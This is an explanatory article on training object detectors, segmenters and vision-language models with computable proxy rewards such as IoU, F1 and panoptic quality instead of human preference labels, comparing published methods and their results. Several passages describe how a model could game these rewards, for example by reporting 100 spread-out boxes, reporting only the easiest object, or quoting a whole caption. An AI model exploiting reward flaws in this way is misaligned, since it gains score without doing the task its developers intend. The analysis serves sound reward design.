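# Training vision models on proxy rewards in place of human feedback

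## What is a proxy reward, and why train a vision model without human feedback?

A proxy reward is a score a computer can calculate, which developers use to train a model in place of the true objective, the performance people actually want. A hospital wants a model that finds tumours and a carmaker wants one that notices cyclists, but nobody can measure either on each of the millions of outputs a model produces during training. Developers therefore score those outputs on a proxy, such as the overlap between a box the model drew and a box a person drew. This practice is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model produces an output, receives a number for it, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher numbers.

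Perception models describe what an image contains. An object detector returns boxes, each with a class label such as "chair" and usually a confidence score. A segmentation model returns a mask, which assigns every pixel to an object or region. A depth model returns a distance for every pixel, and a captioning model returns a sentence. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and produce text, which may include box coordinates.

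Developers usually train all of these models by imitation first. People attach reference answers, or annotations, to a large set of images, and the model learns to reproduce them pixel by pixel or token by token (a token is one symbol in an output sequence). The detector in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023), built at Google Research, uses six tokens for each box: four coordinates, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, then a class and a confidence. Imitation raises the probability of each annotated token. If the annotated edge lies at position 500, the standard loss is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 501 or on 900, although a box with its edge at 501 would be nearly perfect and one with its edge at 900 would be useless. Pinto and colleagues describe models trained this way as "agnostic of the actual task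 risk", meaning that the training signal does not reflect how serious an error is in use.

### How a detection gets its score

The usual measure of a single box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and reference boxes share, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$IoU(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels that sits 20 pixels too far to the right of a reference box of the same size shares 8,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.67. If the prediction is also 20 pixels too low, the IoU drops to 0.47.

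Scoring a whole image takes more than that, because a detector can also miss objects or report ones that aren't there. Suppose a street photograph shows four pedestrians and a detector reports five boxes. A common rule counts a box as correct if it reaches an IoU of 0.5 with a reference box that hasn't already been matched to another prediction. If three boxes pass, the other two are false positives and the fourth pedestrian is a false negative. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 3/5 or 0.6. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, is 3/4 or 0.75.

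Average precision also depends on the confidence scores. Suppose the five boxes are ranked from most to least confident, and the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is then 1, 1 and 0.75 at the points where recall reaches 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the area under the curve is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The same boxes would score lower if the detector were most confident in the two false ones. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, averages this area over object classes and usually over several IoU thresholds.

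These metrics depend on human annotations, which are inexact. For *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's collaborative behaviour, two annotators drew boxes around faces and hands in the same frames. Their 8,492 matched pairs had a mean IoU of 0.808, and only 85.1% reached 0.5, the usual threshold for a correct detection. About one pair in seven would therefore have failed if one annotator's boxes had been a model's predictions and the other's the reference. Agreement was highest on faces, at about 0.89, because a few pixels of difference matter less on a large, stable region than on a small hand.

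IoU also doesn't closely match what people care about. In the four user studies in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022), the boxes people accepted and preferred differed from the IoU ranking. Earlier work had found that crowd workers accept boxes with an IoU below 0.5. In a rating study in the thesis *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), people could give the same rating to a box on a small object and a box on a large one even though their IoUs differed by about 15%. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows a different problem with thin diagonal objects. Two almost identical predictions of such an object can have boxes that differ so much in area that one counts as a hit and the other as a false positive.

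### Why people rarely supply the score

Much of language models' conversational manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, describe the usual method. Developers first train a model on demonstrations. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and their choices become preference labels. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred output the higher score, on the assumption that people prefer output A to output B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers then tune the first model to score well with the reward model. The reward model is itself a proxy, but it is trained on human comparisons. Developers have also applied RLHF to vision-language models (VLMs). *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*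 (2024) gives LLaVA-RLHF as a prominent example, which aimed to make the model's answers more factually accurate.

Training on human feedback is much less common for models that output boxes, masks or depth maps. The first obstacle is the number of outputs to score. In one detection run, Pinto and colleagues tuned a model for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, with two sampled outputs per image, which makes about 51 million outputs. At ten seconds per output, a person would need about 71 working years to score them all.

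People don't have to score every output themselves, because they can label a limited set of pairs and train a reward model to score the rest. But labeling even a limited set can take a lot of work. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) cites one preference dataset for VLMs that took 58 annotators and domain experts two months of intensive work. That dataset covered general tasks such as conversation, mathematics and video understanding; for chest X-rays, the annotators would have to be radiologists. The work can also recur. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, says that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a model that has changed during training, and retrains the reward model on new outputs.

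A single human judgement can also require checking a lot of output. The detector of Pinto and colleagues can report up to 100 boxes for an image, so carefully comparing two outputs may mean inspecting 200 boxes, and a single verdict would not record which boxes were wrong. A mask of 512 by 512 pixels assigns labels to more than 260,000 pixels. Images with hundreds of objects, such as aerial photographs and dense crowds, are presumably harder to judge, though this is an inference from the size of the output, not a measured failure rate.

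Someone looking at a photograph can usually tell which of two cars is nearer, but it is much harder to judge by eye whether the nearer one is 23 or 27 metres away. A person's preference between two depth maps would therefore probably carry little information about errors of that size. A laser scanner measures the distance directly.

The best reason to train a vision model without human feedback may be that perception often has a right answer. Nguyen and colleagues note that preference labels are most useful where absolute correctness is hard to define and relative quality is easier to judge, as with the style of a caption. Correctness is easier to define for a box around a bus. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that many visual tasks come with well-defined annotations. These make a verifiable reward possible, in which a fixed rule compares the output with a known answer and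 no learned judge is needed. The user studies on IoU can be read as evidence both for and against such rewards. If people accept loose boxes, their preferences would be poorly suited to teaching a model to place edges precisely, but tuning a model on IoU may also produce more precision than people want.

### How a reward changes the model

A metric such as mAP involves matching, sorting and thresholds, so developers cannot simply differentiate it and follow the slope, as they do with an imitation loss. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, gets round this. The model samples an output, receives a reward r, and changes each of its weights w by

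$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln P(\text{output})}{\partial w}$$

where α is a step size and b is a baseline, a reference level for the reward. The last factor is the direction in which the sampled output becomes more probable. An output that scores above the baseline therefore becomes more likely, one that scores below it becomes less likely, and the size of the step grows with the gap. Williams proved that the average of these updates never points away from higher expected reward. The algorithm needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from any program, or indeed from a person.

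Pinto and colleagues used a very simple form of the method, in which they drew two outputs for each image and used the second's reward as the baseline for the first. If the first scored 0.7 and the second 0.5, the update raised the probability of the first with weight 0.2. They thought training this way from scratch was most likely infeasible. With 1,000 possible values for each of four coordinates, a single box has a trillion possible encodings, and a model that guessed at random would almost never find one worth reinforcing. They therefore trained the model by imitation first, to give it a sensible place to search.

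Most recent work on VLMs uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older and widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with a second network, called a critic. GRPO drops the critic, which by the estimate of Wu and colleagues roughly halves memory and compute. For each input the model samples a group of complete outputs, or rollouts, and each rollout receives an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of the group:

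$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

where r is the rollout's own reward, m is the mean reward in its group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a VLM has to locate "the dog on the left" and samples four boxes with IoUs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each IoU and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update then raises the probability of every token in the best rollout with weight 1.34 and lowers the probability of every token in the worst with the same weight. The algorithm also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. This limits how much one lucky sample can change the model.

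The division can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones, which matters when annotations are imperfect. Four boxes with IoUs of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 produce exactly the same advantages as the four above, although the differences between them are far smaller than the disagreement between the two *ChildGaze* annotators. When all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. *AgentMath* (2025), another paper on language models, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

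Such updates seem mainly to shift probability among outputs the model could already produce. When Pinto and colleagues sampled more than 100 captions per image from a model trained only by imitation, the samples usually included some high-scoring captions, but the model's probabilities did not distinguish them from the rest. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Reinforcement learning made the majority answer among many samples more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. These results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that are small by present standards.

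Many developers add a brake, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the starting point:

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{tuned}}\left[\ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Training subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a weight β, from the objective. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but may slow its learning. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Shen and colleagues used the same value when the model had to find one described object, and zero when it had to detect every object of several classes. *AgentMath* omits the penalty to let the model explore more freely, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Pinto and colleagues saw no need for a penalty and attributed this partly to the imitation stage. The penalty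 limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Within that limit, the model can still raise its score by exploiting flaws in the reward, which is called reward hacking.

### Preference labels and annotations

Papers in this field often describe their methods as free of human input, but each claim needs checking because a method can avoid human preference labels and still use human annotations. A preference label is a judgement that one model output is better than another, while an annotation is a reference answer for an image. *Vision-R1* (2025) has "Human-Free Alignment" in its title. The supplementary material to the conference version, *Vision-R1* (2026), states that the method does not rely on human preference data. It also lists 49,000 training samples from existing annotated collections: 30,000 from COCO, a set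 of everyday photographs in which people outlined the objects; 9,000 from two detection datasets with a wide range of categories; and 10,000 from RefCOCO and Visual Genome, which pair regions of an image with descriptions. The rewards include precision and recall, which cannot be calculated without reference boxes.

Human judgement may have entered even earlier. *Vision-R1* tunes two models, including Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers had already used direct preference optimisation, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This method needs no separate reward model and learns from preference pairs, which can come from people or from other models. Work that also tries to remove annotations faces a similar difficulty. Tan, Cao and colleagues observe in *Beyond Human Data* that existing methods in which a multimodal model learns from data it generates still need annotations from people or from GPT models.

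"Human-free" methods do save repeated labour. A reference box can score any number of new outputs, whereas a preference label compares two particular outputs, which the model no longer produces once training has changed it. Shen and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question and trained on their data twice, so each box scored 16 rollouts without anyone looking at the image again.

### Where proxy rewards come from

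Developers draw on several sources, and some need no annotations at all.

- A benchmark metric compares the output with an annotation, as when Shen and colleagues use the IoU itself as the reward.
- A hand-written rule checks a property that needs no reference answer, such as valid formatting or, in an experiment by Pinto and colleagues on colouring grey photographs, the share of vividly coloured pixels.
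- A self-made task supplies its own questions and answers, as in the system of He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisPlay*, which rewards generated questions for difficulty and diversity.
- Another model can judge the output, for instance CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image.
- A model can also provide its own reward, which is the approach of *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*.
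- A simulator or a downstream system can return the consequences of an output, and Pinto and colleagues propose tuning a perception model for the probability that a robot's grasp succeeds.

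## How is a benchmark metric turned into a reward?

Metrics such as mAP give one number for a whole collection of images, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. Scoring every image separately and taking the average generally gives a different number, because average precision ranks the boxes from all the images in a single list. Suppose a test set has two photographs, each with one pedestrian. In the first, a detector reports one correct box with a confidence of 0.5. In the second, it reports a correct box at 0.9 and a false one at 0.8. Scored separately, each photograph has an average precision of 1, because its correct box ranks first. In the combined list, the false box ranks between the two correct ones, so precision is 2/3 when recall reaches 1, and average precision is 0.83.

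Panoptic quality (PQ) has a similar problem. It is the usual score for panoptic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class and also separates individual objects of the same class. For each class,

$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched pairs}} IoU}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

where TP is the number of predicted regions that match a reference region, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. The final score is the average over classes. Suppose one image contains a single car, which the model outlines with an IoU of 0.8, and another contains nine cars, of which the model finds one, also with an IoU of 0.8. The first image has a PQ of 0.8 and the second a PQ of 0.8/(1 + 4), or 0.16, which average to 0.48. Over the two images together, PQ is 1.6/(2 + 4), or 0.27. A developer who wants to train on either metric therefore needs a per-image reward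 that moves roughly in step with it.

### From the metric to a score for each image

CIDEr, a standard captioning metric, is easy to turn into a reward. It compares a generated caption with several captions that people wrote for the same image, and gives less weight to words that are common across the dataset. A developer can calculate those weights once, on the training captions, and then score each new caption separately. Researchers were already using CIDEr as a reward in 2017. When Pinto and colleagues trained their smaller model with this reward, using seven other sampled captions as the baseline, its CIDEr score rose from 120.0 to 134.5.

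They then applied the same two stages, imitation followed by REINFORCE, to segmentation and detection. To their knowledge, nobody had previously optimised rewards for vision tasks whose output isn't text. Their panoptic reward replaces the ratio in PQ with a sum:

$$r = \sum_{\text{matched pairs}} IoU - 0.3 \times FP$$

The reward has no separate term for a missed object, but that object adds nothing to the sum, so the reward is lower by the IoU a detection would have added. An image with thirty objects can receive a much larger reward than an image with two. The baseline reduces the effect of this difference because it is the reward of a second output for the same image.

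The model generates a sequence of 256 tokens, a second network turns the sequence into a map of 512 by 512 pixels, and the whole map receives a single reward, which is little information to train on. PQ still rose from 43.1 to 46.1 after 30,000 steps on COCO. A version trained only by imitation, on images with about six times as many pixels, scored 45.8. When Pinto and colleagues looked at the outputs, the tuned model seemed better at avoiding incoherent regions, especially around small objects.

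The first reward for detection targets recall. It counts the reference boxes that the model matched and subtracts 0.3 for each duplicate, meaning a box that matches an object another box has already matched. There is no penalty for a box that matches no object. The model can report at most 100 boxes, so it scores well by reporting all 100 and spreading them out. Average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%.

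The same reward can also suit mAP, even though mAP takes precision into account, because a false box lowers average precision only if it ranks above a correct one. In the street photograph with four pedestrians from the previous section, the fifth and least confident box was false, and removing it would have left the average precision at 0.69. A detector can therefore report many doubtful boxes with little effect on its mAP, if it gives them low confidence.

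Pinto and colleagues used this property to split the task in two. They used REINFORCE to train the model to choose which boxes to report, averaging the recall reward over several IoU thresholds and weighting each class according to its frequency in the training set. They used a separate supervised loss to train the model to predict the IoU of each box it had sampled, which served as the confidence score. mAP rose from 39.2% to 54.3%, although the paper elsewhere gives the starting value as 40.2%. Pix2seq, an earlier detector that also writes boxes as tokens, reached 47.1% with a model of the same size and slightly larger images. Its developers had randomly shifted the annotated boxes and added fake ones to the training data to make the model report more objects.

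The gains are large, but they are measured on the metric that the rewards approximate. Pinto and colleagues treat the validation metric as the true objective for the experiment, but write that the two might differ significantly in real use. The method needs no preference labels, but all the detection and segmentation rewards depend on COCO's annotations, so they can't score an unannotated image.

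### Rewards for models that write boxes as text

Most later work uses GRPO and starts from a general VLM. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun et al., ICCV 2025) sums three rewards. The IoU reward is the average IoU of the reported boxes, counting a box as zero if its IoU with a reference box is below 0.5. The confidence reward is also an average over the reported boxes, where a box with stated confidence c scores c if it matches a reference box and 1 − c if it doesn't. The format reward checks that the reasoning and the answer are between the required tags.

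Because the average covers only reported boxes, the reward has no term for missed objects. If a street contains four pedestrians and the model reports only the easiest one, with an IoU of 0.9 and full confidence, the IoU and confidence rewards add up to 1.9. If it reports all four, each with an IoU of 0.8 and full confidence, the total falls to 1.8, even though the model found every pedestrian.

The confidence reward also pushes the model to state full confidence in any box that is more likely right than wrong, and zero confidence in any other. Suppose a box has a 70% chance of being correct. A stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.7. A model that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would no longer rank a box with a 95% chance of being correct above one with a 60% chance, and mAP depends on that ranking. The supervised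 loss of Pinto and colleagues avoids this problem by training the model to predict the IoU itself.

These effects follow from the formulas, but the experiments still show clear improvements. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the paper, reports results for eight COCO categories with eight training images each. Training with the reward raised the mAP of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, from 19.6 to 47.4, while imitation on the same images raised it to 30.2. With one image per category, the reward raised it to 33.6, while imitation left it at 19.5.

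In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on some COCO categories and tested them on 17 others, and the stronger starting model gained less. The 2-billion-parameter model improved from 9.6 to 27.9, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 25.0 to 32.3. Some of the small model's improvement may therefore have come from learning a task it initially did very poorly.

Lowering the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced mAP on the eight categories from 47.4 to 45.1, and raising it to 0.7 reduced it to 43.6. A low threshold accepts poor boxes, while a high one leaves few matches to learn from. Halving the weight of any one of the three rewards reduced mAP by 1.7 to 3.4 points, and the IoU reward had the largest effect.

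### Matching boxes to objects

When an image contains several objects, a program has to match predicted boxes to reference boxes before it can calculate any of these rewards. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each prediction with at most one reference and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score.

Suppose two pedestrians, Ann and Ben, stand close together and a detector reports two boxes. The first box has an IoU of 0.8 with Ann and 0.7 with Ben. The second has an IoU of 0.7 with Ann and 0.37 with Ben. A program that takes the best available pair first would assign the first box to Ann. That leaves the second box for Ben, and their IoU of 0.37 is below the usual threshold of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm instead maximizes the total IoU. It assigns the first box to Ben and the second to Ann, for a total of 1.4 rather than 1.17,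 and both pedestrians count as found.

The method of matching boxes made a large difference when Yu and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter VLM. Training with Hungarian matching raised its COCO average precision from 16.1 to 31.9, while matching the boxes in sequence raised it to only 23.5. Imitation alone reached 25.9. The paper says that 31.9 matches or even exceeds the scores of specialised detectors, but its own comparison supports this only for YOLOv3, which scored 27.9. Faster R-CNN scored 35.6 and DETR 42.0.

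Yu and colleagues also added the parts of their reward one at a time, using 10,000 training images:

| Reward | COCO average precision |
|---|---|
| Format and IoU | 18.8 |
| Plus correct class | 20.2 |
| Plus F1 | 27.6 |
| Plus a penalty for missed objects | 28.1 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Adding it to the reward produced by far the largest improvement, 7.4 points, probably because it was the first part of the reward to penalize the model for objects it failed to report.

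*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single formula to penalize both missed objects and extra boxes. Its model, Rex-Omni, first learned by imitation from 22 million images. In that stage the correct sequence fixes the number of boxes, so the model never has to determine when to stop. Afterwards it tended to miss objects or report the same object repeatedly. To correct this, each reference box is scored by its IoU with the predicted box that overlaps it most, or zero if the class is wrong. The sum of these scores is divided by the number of reference boxes to give a kind of recall, and by the number of predicted boxes to give a kind of precision. The reward is the F1 of the two, so every duplicate lowers it by adding to the number of predictions.

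This matching isn't one-to-one, so one predicted box can match two objects. For example, if two reference boxes of equal size are 100 pixels wide and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, a single predicted box of the same size halfway between them has an IoU of 0.6 with each. The sum is 1.2, which makes recall 0.6 and precision 1.2, above its normal maximum of 1. The reward is 0.8, whereas two separate boxes, each with an IoU of 0.75 with its own object, would get a reward of only 0.75. Hungarian matching would remove this advantage by counting the halfway box only once.

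Jiang and colleagues don't report that their model learned to do this, and its results improved. On COCO, F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 68.2 to 72.0. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 70.1 to 76.3, while recall rose from 66.4 to 68.1. At the strict threshold of 0.95, F1 barely changed, from 15.8 to 15.9. Although the reward contains the exact IoU, the model seems to have learned to report fewer wrong or repeated boxes more than it learned to place edges precisely. The reward stage took about 24 hours on 8 processors, compared with about 8 days on 64 for imitation, or less than 2% of the processor time.

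About 8.9 million of Rex-Omni's 22 million training images come from public datasets, and other models, including an existing detector called DINO-X, annotated most of the rest. The reward stage used 66,000 examples from this pool. A rule that compares a predicted box with a reference box is technically verifiable, even when the reference is another detector's output and may be wrong.

### Counting errors in crowded scenes

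Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, use a simpler reward than most of their predecessors. They work at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and start from Falcon Perception, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that lists objects one after another, giving each a centre, a size and a mask. In crowds it often stopped too early or listed the same object several times. Their reward pairs predictions with references by Hungarian matching, accepts only pairs with an IoU above 0.5, and counts what is left over:

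$$r = -(FN + 0.3 \times FP)$$

The reward is zero for a perfect answer. It falls by 1 for each missed object and by 0.3 for each false or duplicate box. A match at an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as a match at 0.99.

On PBench, a benchmark in which a model has to outline every object that fits a description, the model's F1 on crowded images rose from 72.3 to 80.5. The segmentation model SAM 3 scored 58.4 on these images, and Qwen3-VL-30B, a much larger general VLM, scored 8.9. The gain was larger on images with more objects. It was below 3 points for images with up to 100 objects, 5.2 for 100 to 200, 12.2 for 200 to 300, and 21.5 for more than 300.

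The result in the most crowded images also depended on how GRPO adjusts for output length. The standard version divides each rollout's contribution by its length so that long and short outputs count equally. This gives each token in a long output a smaller update, and complete answers for crowded images are long. Chaybouti and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead. In a separate comparison on images with more than 300 objects, F1 was 69.8 with the constant and 61.2 with the standard version. On images with 50 to 300 objects, the standard version was slightly ahead.

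Detectors commonly remove duplicates from the model's output by discarding any box or mask that overlaps another too much, which can also delete real objects that stand close together. When one such step, which removes objects whose centres nearly coincide, was switched off, F1 on the crowded images fell by 7.5 points for the original model and about 0.2 for the tuned one. The reward penalises duplicates without a specific rule for them. The Hungarian algorithm leaves each duplicate unmatched, so it counts as a false positive and lowers the rollout's reward relative to others in its group.

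Part of the gain comes from the training data. The developers ran the original model on 2,500 crowded images and had people correct its masks by deleting duplicates and adding missed objects. For difficult descriptions, they sampled several answers per image and used GPT-5 to find cases where the model's default answer was wrong but another sample was right. They used the right sample as the reference, which added about 11,000 examples without human annotation. Neither set contains human preference labels, but the crowded scenes, where the method does best, rely on human corrections.

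To separate the effect of the data from that of the reward, Chaybouti and colleagues also trained the original model by imitation on the same examples. This raised F1 on the crowded images from 71.9 to 77.3, well over half of the improvement from the reward. But the imitation model repeated itself more, producing 248 masks per image, compared with 182 before training and 156 with the reward. Without duplicate removal, its F1 fell to 62.5, while the reward-trained model still scored 78.8. The comparison isn't quite even, because the imitation model went through the data once, while the reward training ran for 600 steps of 64 examples, or nearly three passes if the set holds about 13,500 examples.

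Chaybouti and colleagues also tried finer-grained rewards, including F1 and the panoptic reward of Pinto and colleagues, which gives more credit for a closer fit. Neither brought a consistent improvement. Yu and colleagues' model did improve with each part they added to its reward, but they started with a reward for IoU, and the part that helped most counted missed and false objects. The Falcon reward already includes those counts, so the finer-grained versions mainly add a different weighting of the errors or a measure of fit. When one rollout finds 280 of 300 objects and another finds 240, a few hundredths of IoU hardly change which is better.

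The fit improved anyway because the model predicts an object's centre first, then predicts its size and mask from that centre. Chaybouti and colleagues applied the reward only to the centres and the text tokens, and the size and mask predictions improved as well. Training the size prediction directly brought no further gain. A model that writes four box coordinates in a row might benefit more from a reward for fit.

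The team trained only on images that contained the described object, and had to exclude from the update the token that indicates whether the object is present. When that token was included, the model lost much of its ability to report that an object was absent.

### What a false alarm should cost

The weight of 0.3 on false alarms can change which detector scores higher. Suppose a street scene contains ten pedestrians. Detector A finds nine of them and raises four false alarms. Detector B finds seven and raises none. Under the Falcon reward, A scores −(1 + 0.3 × 4), or −2.2, and B scores −3.0, so A ranks higher. If a false alarm counted as much as a missed pedestrian, A would score −5 and B would score −3, so B would rank higher. The two detectors tie when the weight is 0.5.

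The other scores also conflict. The table assumes that every correct box has an IoU of 0.8 and that no false alarm overlaps a person.

| Score | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(missed + 0.3 × false alarms) | −2.2 | −3.0 | A |
| −(missed + false alarms) | −5.0 | −3.0 | B |
| Sum of IoUs − 0.3 × false alarms | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |
| Average IoU of the reported boxes | 0.55 | 0.80 | B |
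| F1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | B |
| Panoptic quality | 0.63 | 0.66 | B |

The third row is the panoptic reward of Pinto and colleagues, and the last is the metric it was meant to improve. They rank the two detectors in opposite orders. The first row and F1, the metric that Chaybouti and colleagues report, also rank them differently. Both papers still found that training on the reward raised the metric. Falcon Perception reported too few objects in crowds, so a reward that was lenient about false alarms helped by encouraging it to report more. Heavier penalties for false alarms worked less well, though a model that began by reporting too many objects might need them.

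The weight also determines how sure a model should be before it reports something. If a possible pedestrian is real with probability p, reporting it saves a penalty of 1 with probability p and incurs a penalty of α, the false-alarm weight, with probability 1 − p. Reporting pays on average when

$$p > \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

With α = 0.3 the threshold is 23%, and with α = 1 it is 50%. Chaybouti and colleagues chose 0.3 because missed objects were the harder problem in crowded images and because that value worked in training. Those are good reasons for a benchmark, but they don't take into account how much harm either error does in use. A driver-assistance system that brakes whenever there is a 23% chance of a pedestrian may be unacceptable, while a tool that marks places for a person to check could reasonably use an even lower threshold. The annotations don't include this information,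 so someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pedestrian. A developer who copies a weight from an earlier paper makes that decision without considering it.

### Rewarding only the final box

All of these rewards score the boxes in the final answer. Many VLMs write a passage of reasoning first, and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a good box also reinforces the text before it. A model asked for "the dog on the left" could describe a dog on the right, output the correct box and receive the full reward for it. The format reward of Liu and colleagues wouldn't catch the mistake, because it checks only the tags around the reasoning.

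Critics of such rewards can point to evidence that the reasoning often doesn't help. Yu and colleagues trained their models with and without it. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 75.1% on RefCOCO, where a model has to find one described object, and average precision from 28.1 to 25.7 on COCO detection. They conclude that current perception tasks don't require an explicit reasoning step. Liu and colleagues instead credit the reasoning with much of their model's improvement, but their main comparison is between reward training and imitation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

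One response is to drop the text altogether, as Falcon Perception-HD does. *Artemis* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for visual perception, keeps the intermediate steps but has the model write them as labelled boxes instead of sentences. These boxes can be checked against the image, so the model can be rewarded for how well it locates relevant objects along the way as well as for its final answer. This requires reference boxes for those objects too. Even if the intermediate boxes are correct, the model may not have used them to reach its answer. A developer could test this by altering them and checking whether the final box changes.

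## What can serve as a reward when there are no annotations?

Nearly every reward in the previous section compares an output with a reference answer. Unannotated images have no reference answers, so a developer needs another way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Usually the developer assumes something about good outputs, for example that they are colourful or that the model produces them often. Training can go wrong wherever the assumption is false.

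### Hand-written rules

Pinto and colleagues used a hand-written rule to tune a model that adds colour to grey photographs. Imitation often leaves such models with faded colours, and a user may want vivid ones. The reward uses Lab, a colour system in which L stands for lightness and two further numbers, a and b, describe the colour. It multiplies two terms:

$$r = (\text{share of pixels with } a^2 + b^2 > 10) \times H(\text{hue})$$

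H is the entropy of the hues in the image, which measures how evenly they are spread over seven bins. If p is the share of the image in each bin, H is the sum of −p ln p over the bins. It is zero when the whole image falls in one bin and reaches its maximum of ln 7, about 1.95, when all seven bins have equal shares.

In only 1,000 training steps, the first term rose from 0.46 to 0.97 and the second from 1.03 to 1.84. If the logarithms were natural, the average tuned image had about 95% of the maximum variety of hues, which is probably more than most real photographs have.

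The rule does not depend on what the photograph shows. If the model correctly makes every pixel of a forest green, the first term is 1 but the second is 0, so the reward is 0. Making half the pixels blue would raise the reward to 0.69. The test for vividness is also very lenient. It accepts any colour more than 3.2 units from grey, while pure red on a standard screen is about 105 units away.

Pinto and colleagues wanted images that were "more visually appealing", but they report no ratings from viewers. Their evidence is a rise in the reward's two terms and a set of randomly chosen examples, which do look more colourful. The reward doesn't require plausible colours, so the model's earlier training by imitation and the short tuning run presumably kept them plausible.

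Rule-based rewards are safer when they check for something every correct output must have, as format rewards do, but many wrong outputs also pass such checks.

### Puzzles with known answers

A developer can also use a program to alter an image or text, then ask the model to find or undo the change. The program records the correct answer, so the reward is verifiable.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *ViCrit* to image descriptions, which are hard to grade automatically because they can be long and can phrase the same facts in many ways. They started with human-written captions averaging 196 words. GPT-4 then changed one detail in each, such as an object, a colour, a count or the text on a sign. The VLM receives the image and the altered caption and has to quote the wrong words. It earns a reward of 0.9 for quoting them correctly and 0.1 for correct formatting. The team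 made 875,000 altered captions from 384,000 images.

Training on this task improved performance on others. Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks, including mathematics and charts, rose from 50.6% to 53.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 59.8% to 63.2% for one with 72 billion. The share of the larger model's captions that mentioned something not in the image fell from 26.4% to 21.0%. The smaller model's accuracy on chart questions rose from 41.4% to 47.8%, although documents and charts made up only about a tenth of the training images.

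The results were less even on the team's own test set of 607 altered captions. The larger model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 42.4% to 43.0%, because large gains on some types of error offset large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 36% to 49% on wrong colours and from 26% to 40% on wrong counts, but fell from 28% to 17% on wrong spatial relations and from 54% to 25% on misquoted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an imbalance in the training data. The mix of errors that GPT-4 inserted therefore probably affected which errors the model learned to find.

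The method needs no preference labels, but it depends on human annotations because people wrote the captions. It also assumes that each caption was correct before GPT-4 changed it. Some weren't, and the team corrected the test captions with the help of another language model and human reviewers, but the paper describes no such correction for the training captions. If a model points out a mistake that was already in a training caption instead of the one GPT-4 added, it gets no reward.

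The matching rule may also have a loophole. It doesn't penalise extra words copied from the caption, and the paper mentions no limit on their number, so a model could apparently earn the full reward by copying the whole caption. The smaller model evidently didn't rely on this, because its score on the test set, which requires an exact match, rose from 21.9% to 35.6%.

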